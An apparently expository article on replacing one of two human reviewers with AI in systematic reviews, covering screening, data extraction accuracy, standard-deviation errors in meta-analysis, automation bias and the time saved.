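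However, a person can oversee the AI without reading every record. Suppose the AI misreads a criterion and discards 30 of the 100 eligible studies. A person who recognizes 87% of eligible abstracts then reads a random fifth of the discarded records, about 970. The chance that they find none of the 30 is roughly 0.3%. Finding one or two would be enough to show the team what had gone wrong, so it could correct the instructions and run the AI again.

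The same sample would work poorly for finding scattered errors. If the AI had wrongly discarded only three studies, the person would miss all three more than half the time. The sample also works poorly in small reviews. If a review had 20 eligible studies and the AI removed six through a misreading, the person would miss the error about a third of the time, so the team would have to read most of what the AI discarded.

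## Can AI take the place of one of two data extractors?

Reviewers make one yes-or-no decision about each record when they screen, but extraction can require them to fill in hundreds of fields for each study, and some of those values go straight into a meta-analysis. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) describes six reviews that ranged from about 42 fields per study, on preventing tobacco use, to about 466, on counselling to prevent heart disease.

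Even a low error rate per field can affect many studies, because each study has many fields. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes* used Elicit to draft its extractions. The drafts differed from the human version in about 0.9% of fields, but 3 of the 15 studies had a discrepancy.

Extraction errors also take more forms than screening errors, which consist of wrongly keeping or wrongly discarding a record. An extractor can leave a field blank, copy the wrong number, miscalculate one or invent one. A wrongly copied number is hard to spot because it does appear in the article. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes an automated system for producing reviews, warns that its model can take data from the wrong table, mistake another outcome for the trial's main one, or confuse results for everyone randomized with results for only those who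 followed the treatment as planned.

Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, found that language models struggled mainly with connecting items rather than recognizing them individually. Models swapped the roles of two variables, attached numbers to the wrong analysis or merged several results into one. They had "near-zero reliability" when extracting complete records, in which each effect size is tied to the right variables and method.

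An error made by both reviewers can be easier to catch in extraction than in screening. Screeners who miss the same study always agree, but two extractors who both get a number wrong may record different numbers, and the mismatch sends someone back to the article. If both leave the same field blank, though, their entries match and the omission can go unnoticed.

### Verifying the AI's work or comparing it with a person's

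An AI can replace one of the two extractors in two ways. In verified extraction, the AI fills in the form and a person checks its answers against the article. In parallel extraction, a person and the AI fill in the form independently, and a second person checks the article wherever their answers differ.

Suppose a form has 100 fields, and the person and the AI each get ten wrong, independently of each other. In verified extraction, the person has to check all 100 of the AI's answers to find its ten errors, and any they miss stay in the review. In parallel extraction, about 19 fields would contain at least one error, and the person and the AI would both be wrong on only about one of them. Nearly all 19 would show up as differences, so the second person would look up about 19 fields instead of 100. However, parallel extraction still requires someone to do a full extraction by hand, which verified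 extraction does not.

Review teams already use AI both to extract data and to check extractions. *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries* used Claude Sonnet 4 to extract data from the abstracts of the included studies, and a reviewer verified each record against the full text. *Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination* reversed the order, using Claude Opus 4.8 to help check extraction decisions against the source documents.

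### When AI extracts and a person verifies

The best evidence on verified extraction comes from a study within reviews, which is a methods experiment conducted inside ongoing reviews. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting 9,341 data elements from 63 studies in six reviews. In one arm, Claude extracted the data and a person verified them, while people did all the work in the other. Adjudicators who did not know which arm the data came from compared the results and checked the article wherever the results differed.

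| | AI extraction, verified by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (95% confidence interval) | 91.0% (90.4% to 91.6%) | 89.0% (88.3% to 89.6%) |
| Major errors (95% confidence interval) | 2.5% (2.2% to 2.8%) | 2.7% (2.4% to 3.1%) |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data put in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

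The AI-assisted arm was slightly more accurate and no worse on major errors, defined in the study as those that could lead to wrong conclusions if uncorrected. Each study had an average of 148 data elements, and both arms left about four major errors per study. Most errors of any severity were omissions. Fabricated data were rare, but slightly more common in the AI-assisted arm even after a person had verified the extraction.

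AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study, but the difference varied widely between reviews. In the tobacco review, the AI-assisted arm took 45 minutes per study and the human arm took 113. In a review of nerve blocks for pain after heart and chest surgery, the AI-assisted arm was slower, at 85 minutes compared with 60. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to track time consistently.

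The small advantage in accuracy is less certain than the confidence intervals suggest. The intervals are about as wide as we would expect if all 9,341 elements were independent, but errors within one article often occur together. For example, a person who misidentifies a treatment group will get many of its numbers wrong. One review also supplied 35% of the elements. The two arms agreed on 77.2% of elements, and the adjudicators checked only the rest, so the same error in both arms would count as correct.

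These figures combine all types of data field, so they do not show whether the AI-assisted arm did as well on outcome data as on descriptions of the studies. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, the study's preprint, concluded that a language model "can improve accuracy". The published article says only that AI assistance may offer a viable and more efficient alternative, which better fits a difference of two percentage points.

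The study used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. A newer model might make fewer errors, but the final result also depends on how carefully people verify its output.

A similar trial of Claude Sonnet 4.6 has not yet reported results. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol, posted as a preprint in June, for extracting 70 fields from each of 100 trials of children's health in Canada. On one team, one person will extract the data and another will verify it, while on the other team Claude will extract the data and a person will verify it. A blinded adjudicator will classify errors as inconsequential, minor or major.

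The planned trial will also test whether Claude's answers change when it repeats the extraction of 25 trials after a week and after a month, and whether Claude can find and correct its own errors. The adjudicator will again check only the items on which the teams differ, so the trial will not detect errors that both teams make in the same way.

### When a person and an AI extract separately

*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI was accurate enough for parallel extraction. The study compared answers from Elicit and ChatGPT (using GPT-4o) with data that two people had extracted independently, for ten articles from each of three completed reviews. Each tool answered three questions per article, about the population, the study design and the review's main outcome.

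| Type of variable | Elicit's recall | ChatGPT's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Population characteristics | 100% | 90% |
| Study design | 100% | 97% |
| Main outcome of the review | 77% | 80% |
| All three | 92% | 89% |

The abstract swaps ChatGPT's figures for population and study design, but the counts in the article support the figures in the table. Both tools did worst on the outcome, the variable most likely to affect a review's conclusions. The scoring was also lenient because an answer with one missing data point counted as correct. Only 73% of Elicit's outcome answers and 70% of ChatGPT's were complete and correct.

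Seven of the 180 answers (4%) contained what Helms Andersen and colleagues call confabulations. Five included values that appeared nowhere in the article, and the other two had a real value with the wrong label or a calculation based on the wrong numbers.

Elicit and ChatGPT rarely made identical errors. Elicit made errors in 10 answers and ChatGPT in 14, and both were wrong on the same question four times. If their errors were independent, we would expect only one or two such overlaps, so some articles were probably harder for both tools. But in three of the four overlaps the errors were different, so comparing the answers would have revealed a problem.

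Helms Andersen and colleagues propose that one person extract the data first, the AI replace the second extractor, and the second person only reconcile the differences. This is a sensible way to use a tool that sometimes invents data, because an invented number is unlikely to match what a person found. However, they compared the AI's answers with finished human data and did not test the proposed workflow, so they did not measure how many human errors the AI would expose or how often the second person would settle a difference wrongly.

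The number of differences could also limit the time saved. The two arms in Gartlehner and colleagues' study differed on 22.8% of elements, or about 34 per study. Wording causes many differences in text fields. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues found that Elicit's answers were equivalent to a person's only 20.7% of the time. Another 29.3% contained more information, and the remaining half matched only partly or deviated.

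If a team used two AI models and had a person check only their disagreements, the person could miss errors the models share. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 384 fields from eight studies of repeat knee surgery in children and adolescents. GPT-5.2 gave answers that were not fully correct for 56 fields and Gemini for 58, and 45 of those fields were the same. If their errors had been independent, about eight or nine fields would have overlapped.

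At least one model was fully correct on 339 fields (88%) by the article's counts, although its abstract gives 95%. In about 27 fields, both models gave the same incomplete answer, so comparing their answers would not have flagged a problem. Many of these shortfalls were minor, since a count without its percentage was graded only "partially correct", and any mistake in the human reference data would count against both models. Even so, the overlap implies a correlation of about 0.75, so a second model would be a poor substitute for a person.

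None of these studies measured how often a person and an AI record the same wrong value, which is the figure a team most needs to judge parallel extraction.

### Numbers, blanks and judgments

In *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025) used 290 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia to develop instructions for extracting 67 fields, then tested the instructions on five new trials. OpenAI's o3 correctly extracted 81.7% of text fields, such as country and study design, and 74.2% of numeric fields. The older GPT-4o scored 68.8% and 60.4%.

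Kataoka and colleagues conclude that the system could help a human reviewer extract text but could not yet replace people for extracting numbers. o3 gave an answer for 93% of the numeric fields that needed one, but the right answer for only 73%, so most of its failures on numbers were wrong values rather than blanks. The test was somewhat stricter for numbers, which had to match the reference data exactly, whereas two people judged whether text had the same meaning. Also, the trials' authors had supplied some of the reference data on request, so no extractor could have found those data in the articles.

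The same study shows how a model can be pushed into filling fields that should stay blank. On ten psoriasis trials from an earlier test, GPT-4o was right 84.4% of the time when it extracted all the fields at once, and 96.3% when it extracted them four at a time and retried any it had left blank.

On the insomnia trials, the same change lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 54.9%, because GPT-4o filled in about 97% of the fields that should have stayed blank. The psoriasis trials had few missing data, so testing on them could hardly reveal this problem. The test by Helms Andersen and colleagues had a similar limitation, since the article answered every question they asked. Review teams often need data that a trial never reported, so a pilot test should include some fields with no answer.

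In other tests, omissions were a larger problem than errors. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* describes a two-year programme that compared AI with completed human reviews on 51,352 data points, under expert supervision. Median completeness was 92% (range 85% to 98%), and median accuracy was 100% (range 98% to 100%). The accuracy figure must leave out missing data, or it could not be so much higher than completeness.

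The AI missed more data in studies with several subgroups, dense reporting or non-significant findings. Omitting non-significant findings is particularly worrying, because a review without them will tend to make treatments look better than they are. A person who checks only the values the AI supplied could find every one correct and still not notice the omissions. To find those, they would have to search the article itself.

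In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) found even larger omissions in data fields that require interpretation. They tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 888 papers about automating literature reviews. The best models gave the right publication year 97% of the time. When the models labelled each paper's computational approach, which could have several labels, the best overlap with the human labels was 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match.

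For free-text fields, the best models recovered only 30% of the evaluation results and 25% of the limitations that people had recorded. The model with the highest precision on evaluation results was right 92% of the time but recovered only about 1% of those results. In a test of the whole process from screening onwards, only 4 of the 33 papers that reached extraction had every field extracted correctly.

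Leading commercial models would probably do better than these, many of which are small or dated. The results also don't show that a second person would do much better on these fields. Zabaleta and Lin did not have a second person independently label every field, and two careful readers might disagree about what counts as a limitation.

### How one wrong number changes a result

Some extraction errors barely matter, while others can change a review's main finding. One serious error is confusing a standard deviation with a standard error, which *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* (Kanellopoulou, Dwan and Richardson, 2025) describes as one of the most common data entry errors. The standard deviation measures how much people's results vary. The standard error measures how precisely the study has estimated their average, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root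 of the number of people. In a group of 25, the standard error is therefore one-fifth of the standard deviation.

Suppose five trials of a blood pressure drug each have 25 people per group and a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. In four trials, the drug lowers blood pressure by 2 mmHg more than a placebo, and in the fifth by 8 mmHg more. The trials are equally precise, so each gets 20% of the weight and the pooled reduction is 3.2 mmHg.

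An extractor then enters the fifth trial's standard error, 2, as its standard deviation. The trial's result is still 8 mmHg, but its variance is 25 times too small. A meta-analysis gives more weight to trials with smaller variances, so this mistake gives the trial too much weight in the pooled result.

| Data and method | Weight of the fifth trial | Pooled reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
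| Correct data | 20% | 3.2 mmHg (0.7 to 5.7) |
| Wrong number, common-effect model | 86% | 7.2 mmHg (6.1 to 8.2) |
| Wrong number, random-effects model | 28% | 3.7 mmHg (−0.1 to 7.5) |

A common-effect model assumes that all trials estimate the same true effect, so a trial that looks very precise dominates the result. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary between trials, which limits any one trial's weight. But it also treats the false difference between the trials as real variation, which widens the interval until it includes zero. The same mistake can therefore make a modest benefit look large and certain under the first model and unproven under the second.

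When trials use different scales, reviewers often divide each trial's difference by its standard deviation before combining the results. Using the standard error by mistake then inflates the effect itself. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* describes a study in which participants' average squat improved from 123 kg to 148 kg. Dividing the 25 kg gain by the standard deviation of 7.7 kg, with a small correction for sample size, gives an effect of 3.1. A published meta-analysis had used the standard error of 1.7 kg instead and reported 14.1.

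Most of these mistakes are less obvious than an effect of 14.1. Sandercock (2024), in *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up*, rechecked a highly cited meta-analysis of whether recreational football improves fitness. Nine of its 16 effects used standard errors in place of standard deviations, although every trial had labelled them clearly. Correcting them reduced the pooled effect from 1.46 to 0.54 standard deviations. Only three of the nine had been large enough to look suspicious.

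The meta-analysis had also found that football improved fitness more than running. That effect fell from 0.68 to 0.29 after the correction, and was no longer statistically significant when Sandercock also removed two apparent duplicates.

Such effects on pooled results may be common. Mathes and colleagues describe a study that checked two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses. In 63% of the meta-analyses, it found a sizeable error in at least one of the two trials. The pooled estimate was also wrong in 70% of the meta-analyses with such an error.

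If a person enters a standard error of 2 in the field for the standard deviation, an AI that extracts the data separately could expose the mistake by entering the correct value, 10. If the article reports only the standard error, however, both might copy the 2 into the wrong field and agree. A person verifying the AI's work might also find the 2 in the article and approve it. Asking each extractor to record how the article labels the number would make the mistake easier to catch.

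### Which fields an AI could take over

An AI could already replace one extractor, through verified extraction, for fields with one clear answer, such as publication year, country or study design. AI tools usually get these fields right, a person can check them quickly, and a mistake rarely changes a pooled result. Verified extraction also suits descriptions of participants and treatments if the person looks for missing details as well as wrong ones.

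Parallel extraction is a better choice for the outcome numbers that go into a meta-analysis. Software can compare numbers exactly. One person also still reads the article without seeing the AI's answer, which matters if people check an AI's work less carefully than they should. The second person should look up every difference and every outcome that both extractors left blank. A Cochrane team would have to justify this departure from the rules, and the evidence for parallel extraction is still indirect.

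Two people should still extract numbers from graphs, supplementary files and complicated tables. *meta-pipe* reports that its system cannot do this reliably, and Helms Andersen and colleagues did not penalise the AI tools for missing data that people had read from graphs.

Fields that require interpretation, such as a study's limitations, also need two people. An AI could suggest passages that both had overlooked, but if it found none, that would be little evidence that the article contained nothing relevant.

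## Do people still catch errors once an AI has spoken?

A reviewer who checks an AI's work sees its answer before forming their own. This exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Reviewers avoid this bias if they judge each record without seeing the AI's decision, though they can still make mistakes.

In the earlier example of 5,000 records, the AI discarded 4,175, including ten eligible studies. Suppose a person checks the discarded records, knowing that the AI rejected them. If they read each abstract as carefully as they would alone, they miss about 1.3 of the ten. If they accept half of the AI's exclusions without question, the loss rises to about 5.7. If they accept all of them, the review loses all ten, as it would with the AI as sole reviewer, although the team could still report that a person had checked every record. Complete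 deference makes ρ equal to 1 in the formula for joint misses.

A reviewer who approved all the AI's decisions without reading the records would be hard to detect. The AI was right about 4,165 of the 4,175 records, so that reviewer would be right 99.8% of the time.

People also defer to each other. Buscemi and colleagues found that extracted data contained more errors when one person verified another's extraction than when both extracted independently. Survey researchers call this dependent verification, and Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, use survey research on it to explain why people accept an AI's suggestions. People try to save effort, rely on first impressions, trust sources they like, and assume that a suggestion must have some logic behind it. Beck and colleagues also warn that when several people see the same suggestions, their agreement can overstate the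 quality of their work.

Some screening software shows reviewers an AI's advice as they screen. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool that displays a model's estimated probability of inclusion, its reasons and the supporting passages beside each abstract. *AISysRev* (2025) describes a tool that can show several models' recommendations while people screen every paper. Two reviewers who see the same advice are no longer fully independent of each other.

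### AI advice on abstracts

The experiments closest to screening come from Utrecht University. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a preprint, reports on 977 people in three groups: Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees, and Western professionals. The researchers registered their plans in advance and randomly assigned each participant to see AI recommendations, AI disapprovals or no AI input while screening abstracts. Every participant saw some abstracts labelled with a prestigious journal, some with a less prestigious journal, and some with no journal.

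In all three groups, the AI's appraisals strongly and consistently influenced what people included. The journal's name had much less effect, mainly making people more likely to include an irrelevant abstract by mistake when it carried a prestigious journal's name.

The AI's advice apparently depended on the participant's group, not the abstract, so it must have been wrong for some abstracts. Participants who followed it would have included irrelevant studies if they were in one group and excluded relevant ones, a more serious mistake, if they were in another.

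The experiments show that AI advice sways people, but this would do less harm in a real review if its AI were usually right. Following good advice also prevents mistakes. A team that wrote its own criteria may also be harder to sway than participants who were given someone else's.

### Checking values an AI extracted

Beck and colleagues tested 2,784 online workers on a task that closely resembles verified extraction. Every worker checked ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and said whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves so they could control the errors. The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

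| Error in the suggested value | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled or invented number | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

People were good at catching numbers that did not match the table but poor at catching errors that required an understanding of the rules. This is a bad sign for data extraction, because some of the most damaging errors, such as a standard error entered as a standard deviation, also take that kind of understanding to spot.

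Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it did not measure how many errors people would have made without them. Some participants probably did not understand the accounting rules. In one table, the suggested value was correct but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a technical distinction, and only 21% of people accepted it. Trained reviewers should do better on their own subject, but some errors remained after verification in the extraction trial by Gartlehner and colleagues.

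Beck and colleagues also tested whether extra effort discouraged people from correcting the AI. Half the participants only had to mark a value as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group flagged fewer values, accepting more wrong ones but rejecting fewer correct ones. These effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% in the second group and 66% in the first, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis.

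In a systematic review, however, accepting a wrong value is worse than rejecting a correct one. Checking a wrongly rejected value against the article takes a few minutes, but a wrongly accepted one can end up in the meta-analysis. Ordinary verified extraction also makes accepting easier than correcting, because accepting the AI's answer takes one click, while correcting it means finding and typing another. A team could reduce this difference in effort by asking the verifier only to flag doubtful values and having someone else look them up.

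Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. At least a week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct values. People who had not taken the survey performed much like the more trusting half, which suggests that a team recruiting checkers without asking about their attitudes may get trusting ones. The study did not assign attitudes at random, so making a trusting person more sceptical might not make them a better checker.

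### Reviewers who edited the machine's work

Studies of RobotReviewer, an older machine-learning tool that suggests risk-of-bias judgments and highlights supporting text, are more reassuring. In *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2019), 41 volunteers, most of them experienced reviewers, each assessed four trials. RobotReviewer had filled in the form for two of them, and the volunteers could change anything they disagreed with.

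People using RobotReviewer changed 9% of its judgments, edited or replaced 38% of the passages it highlighted, and spent an average of more than 12 minutes on each assisted article. Soboczenski and colleagues, who include RobotReviewer's developers, take this as evidence that people engaged with the task and did not automatically accept the suggestions.

The edits show that many volunteers read the highlighted text. But someone can tidy a quotation without questioning the judgment it supports, and the volunteers left 91% of judgments unchanged. This could mean that the tool was right 91% of the time and the volunteers checked it carefully, or that it was much less accurate and they missed its errors. The study had no separate answer key, so we can't tell which. Time spent is also weak evidence of careful checking. In the emissions experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table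 whether or not they judged the value correctly.

One volunteer liked the suggested text "so long as it doesn't make people lazy", and another worried that reviewers might read only the highlighted passages.

Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*, tested the same tool, RobotReviewer, in two reviews under way at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. Six reviewers, who were told to read RobotReviewer's output, assessed 26 trials. They accepted 83% of its judgments, while the final judgments agreed with an individual reviewer's 81% of the time. These similar rates are only weak evidence that people trusted the tool about as much as each other, because the reviewers helped make the final judgments, whereas RobotReviewer could only influence them through what people had read.

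The pattern of corrections is better evidence that the Norwegian reviewers used their own judgment. Almost half of their changes to RobotReviewer's answers (13 of 27) concerned one question, whether the people measuring outcomes knew which treatment each patient had received. The reviewers rarely corrected each other on that question, so they seem to have recognized a weakness in the tool and agreed on what the answer should be. Newer and more experienced reviewers corrected the tool about equally often, though with only six people the study could have missed a difference.

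Jardim and colleagues wanted to include a comparison without RobotReviewer, but neither project leader was interested in a fully manual assessment. A larger randomized trial by Arno and colleagues, *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022), included such a comparison. For each study, one of the two reviewers, chosen at random, received a form that RobotReviewer had filled in, and the other received a blank form. Seven of the 15 teams that joined finished the trial, which covered 145 studies.

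Reviewers who saw the AI suggestions were 88.8% accurate, compared with 90.2% for those who did not. The trial found no meaningful loss of accuracy, although its confidence interval ran from 9.3 percentage points worse to 6.5 points better. This is the strongest evidence that AI suggestions need not make reviewers less accurate overall. The average could still hide automation bias, because good suggestions may have prevented some mistakes while bad ones caused others.

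The trial also showed the machine's output to only one reviewer in each pair, as Arno, Elliott and colleagues planned in *The effect of incorporating RobotReviewer suggestions into risk-of-bias assessments conducted within Covidence*. If a bad suggestion misled that reviewer, the other could still disagree. A team that replaces the second person with the AI loses this independent human reviewer, so the trial's result does not show that the replacement would be safe.

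### Willingness to skip the check

RobotReviewer produces a few judgments and quotations for each trial, but language models can write whole summaries, which take longer to check and may look finished. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a system that plans a review, helps find papers and writes a report. A person must approve its work at three points before it continues.

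After using CoSLR for about 15 minutes, 63 people rated how much they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. Twenty-two (35%) chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, 22 were neutral and 19 expressed low trust. People who trusted the output more also expected the system to save them more time.

This does not mean that a third of reviewers would skip the check, because the participants were mostly students and researchers in software engineering, some may never have done a systematic review, and none completed one during the test. Saying you trust a summary is also different from putting your name to it. But the study shows a weakness in any rule that requires a person to approve AI output, including a formal duty of oversight. In CoSLR, a person can satisfy each checkpoint with a single confirmation, without reading anything.

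### How far mammography is a guide

In breast screening, too, two people often read the same material independently. Inside Precision Medicine reported an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category almost 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even in the most experienced group, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5% when the AI was wrong.

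Part of the drop may reflect the loss of helpful advice rather than the harm of bad advice. The experiment cannot separate these effects because all the radiologists saw suggestions. If inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time alone, for example, good advice would have raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and bad advice would have lowered it by at least 40.

Radiology is also a poor comparison for some systematic review tasks. A radiologist has to interpret an image and can't look up the right category. A person verifying a sample size can find it in the article, so they should depend much less on the AI's opinion. Judging a vague abstract or a trial's risk of bias is more like reading a mammogram, because it requires interpretation.

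In other respects, reviewers may be worse off. A cancer that both readers miss may cause symptoms later, and the clinic can then learn from the mistake, but nobody is likely to tell a review team about an eligible trial it discarded. In the experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, whereas the AI in the 5,000-record example is wrong about only one in 418 of the records it discards. People probably find it harder to stay alert for errors that rare.

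### When people trust the AI too little

As well as deferring too much to AI, people can trust it too little. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues found that people trusted the same information less when it was labeled as written by AI. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed people overall.

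Distrust is a particular danger when the AI acts as a checker. In the 5,000-record example, the AI flags about 710 of the records a person has excluded, but only about 12 of those flags are correct. After dozens of false alarms, the person may start dismissing flags without rereading the abstracts. The review would lose about 1.3 eligible studies if the person acted on every correct flag. If they dismissed half of the correct flags, it would lose about seven, which is still fewer than the 13 it would lose with no checker.

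Automation bias does much less harm in this design. A person who accepts every flag sends about 700 extra records to full-text screening, which is tedious but loses no eligible studies. Using the AI as a checker therefore has an advantage over having a person verify its exclusions, because if the person stops paying attention to the checker's flags, the result is still no worse than one person working alone.

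### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Hiding the AI's output until the person has decided is the best-supported remedy. It prevents the influence that the Utrecht experiments measured, and a team can usually do it by changing a setting or keeping the AI's decisions in a separate file. If the AI is added to two human screeners, the team should hide its output until both have finished, because one wrong suggestion could otherwise mislead them both.

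The influence can return during adjudication. If the adjudicator always sides with the AI, the review loses the ten studies that the AI would have missed alone. If the adjudicator always sides with the person, it loses 13, and the AI has contributed nothing. Hiding which decision came from the AI should help, since people react to the label as well as the content, but this has not been tested directly in systematic reviews. The team would also have to hide or rewrite the reasons given for each decision, because a model's explanations are often easy to recognize.

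Hiding the AI's output from reviewers does not stop the reviewers from influencing the AI. Macnamara (2026), a commentary on using AI as a partner in meta-analysis, points out that repeatedly revising the instructions may make the AI's coding less independent. If a team adjusts the instructions until the AI agrees with one reviewer, the AI may repeat that reviewer's misreading of the criteria. It would be safer to develop the instructions on a small set of records that both human reviewers had already judged and discussed, and then keep the instructions fixed.

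Recording the person's decision first is a weaker version of the same remedy, because the person sees the AI's answer afterwards and may change their mind. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Islam and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which these techniques reduced overreliance on AI, though people found them less useful than quicker designs. Keeping both the first and final decisions would let a team see how often the AI changed someone's mind and check whether those changes were right.

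Deciding first may also make people stubborn. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more and accepted them more readily when these matched their own judgment. A reviewer who has already excluded a trial may treat the AI's agreement as confirmation and its disagreement as a mistake. This is another reason to have a different person settle disagreements.

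In the emissions experiment, half the participants could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but they were not meaningfully more accurate than the others. This may be because the bonus was only £0.75, or because the task was too difficult for extra effort to help.

### Remedies that are only plausible

Planting known errors among the AI's answers would let a team measure how many its checkers catch. Beck and colleagues' experiment shows how informative this can be but gives little reason to think planted errors make people more vigilant. Participants whose first three suggestions were all wrong did no better on the next seven than those whose first three were all right. The experiment did not test whether telling people about the errors they had missed would help.

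A team would need to plant a fair number of errors to learn much. If a checker caught 16 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Some of the errors would also have to be difficult, such as a result for the wrong group of patients, because a checker who spots misplaced digits may still miss those. And the team would have to keep a reliable list of the planted values so that none reached the meta-analysis.

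*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes a related safeguard for teams that run a model several times and accept only unanimous decisions. People would check a sample of those decisions for systematic errors. This could reveal a badly worded instruction, but only if they did not simply defer to the unanimous verdict, so they should also judge the sample blind.

Requiring the AI to quote the article is likely to expose invented numbers, because the AI would have to invent the quotation too, and a reviewer or a simple text search could find that it isn't in the article. It would help less when the number is real but the AI has misinterpreted it. A quotation also doesn't show what the AI left out, and it may keep the reviewer's attention on one passage when the correction is in a footnote or another table.

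The quotation may be more useful if the person has to find it. For the most consequential decisions, Islam and colleagues suggest more demanding checkpoints, such as having to open the source or confirm individual claims against it. The emissions experiment suggests that people should have to do this whether they accept or reject an answer, because requiring extra work only for rejections will encourage them to accept.

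An AI's written reasons could help reviewers catch its errors or make them miss more. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), a field experiment on judging proposals for innovations, found that people who engaged more deeply with an AI's recommendation to reject a proposal on objective grounds overrode it more often, especially when the AI gave a narrative. That suggests closer scrutiny, but people can also override an AI that is right. A fluent reason for a wrong exclusion might lead a reviewer who is tired or new to the subject to check it less closely.

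Rotating checkers has the least evidence behind it. It would stop one very trusting person from verifying an entire review, and a fresh reader might notice an error that a colleague had grown used to. Participants in the emissions experiment spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on later ones, but they may have been learning the task rather than losing interest. Rotation could reduce accuracy if each new checker had to learn the criteria.

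### Can people who only verify keep their skills?

A checker needs to be able to recognize a correct decision. Reviewers learn much of this by screening studies and extracting data themselves, then finding out why a colleague disagreed. If AI makes the first attempt at every task, new reviewers may never get this practice, and experienced ones may lose some of their ability to work without AI.

Direct evidence on skill loss among reviewers is lacking. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which working with AI improved people's immediate performance but left them more bored and less motivated when they worked alone again. Boredom is not skill loss, but it could also make someone worse at checking.

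Beginners may be the most likely to miss an AI's errors. In Jardim and colleagues' study, the less experienced reviewers were generally more positive about RobotReviewer. The group as a whole valued discussing judgments with another person. In the CoSLR study, 43.5% of people who did not identify as researchers expressed high trust in unchecked output, compared with 30% of those who did, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

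A team could have each reviewer screen or extract a random tenth of the material without seeing the AI's output. In a search of 5,000 records, that would be 500 abstracts and about ten eligible studies, which is too few to measure a reviewer's sensitivity precisely but enough to keep them in practice. New reviewers should probably do much more of their early work this way and discuss their disagreements with a colleague before they start checking an AI.

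## How much time and money does it save?

Replacing one of two reviewers with an AI removes hours of reading but adds hours of checking, and most of the review's other work stays the same. The saving is therefore much smaller than developers usually quote for their tools.

### What a review costs

The usual estimate that a review takes 67 weeks comes from Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews*. They measured the time from registered start date to publication for 192 reviews in PROSPERO, a public register of planned reviews. The average was 67.3 weeks, and the range was 6 to 186. They searched the register in July 2014, when its oldest entries were little more than three years old, so the slowest reviews had not had time to appear.

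Studies with longer follow-up give similar medians, but also show how many reviews remain unpublished. *Unpublished systematic reviews and financial support* followed 326 reviews registered in 2011 and early 2012. The median time to publication was 16.3 months, but 26% were still unpublished after more than five years. For reviews of animal studies, *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review of animal studies?* reports medians of 11.5 months to submission and 16.2 months to publication. The review teams had expected to finish in 6.8 months.

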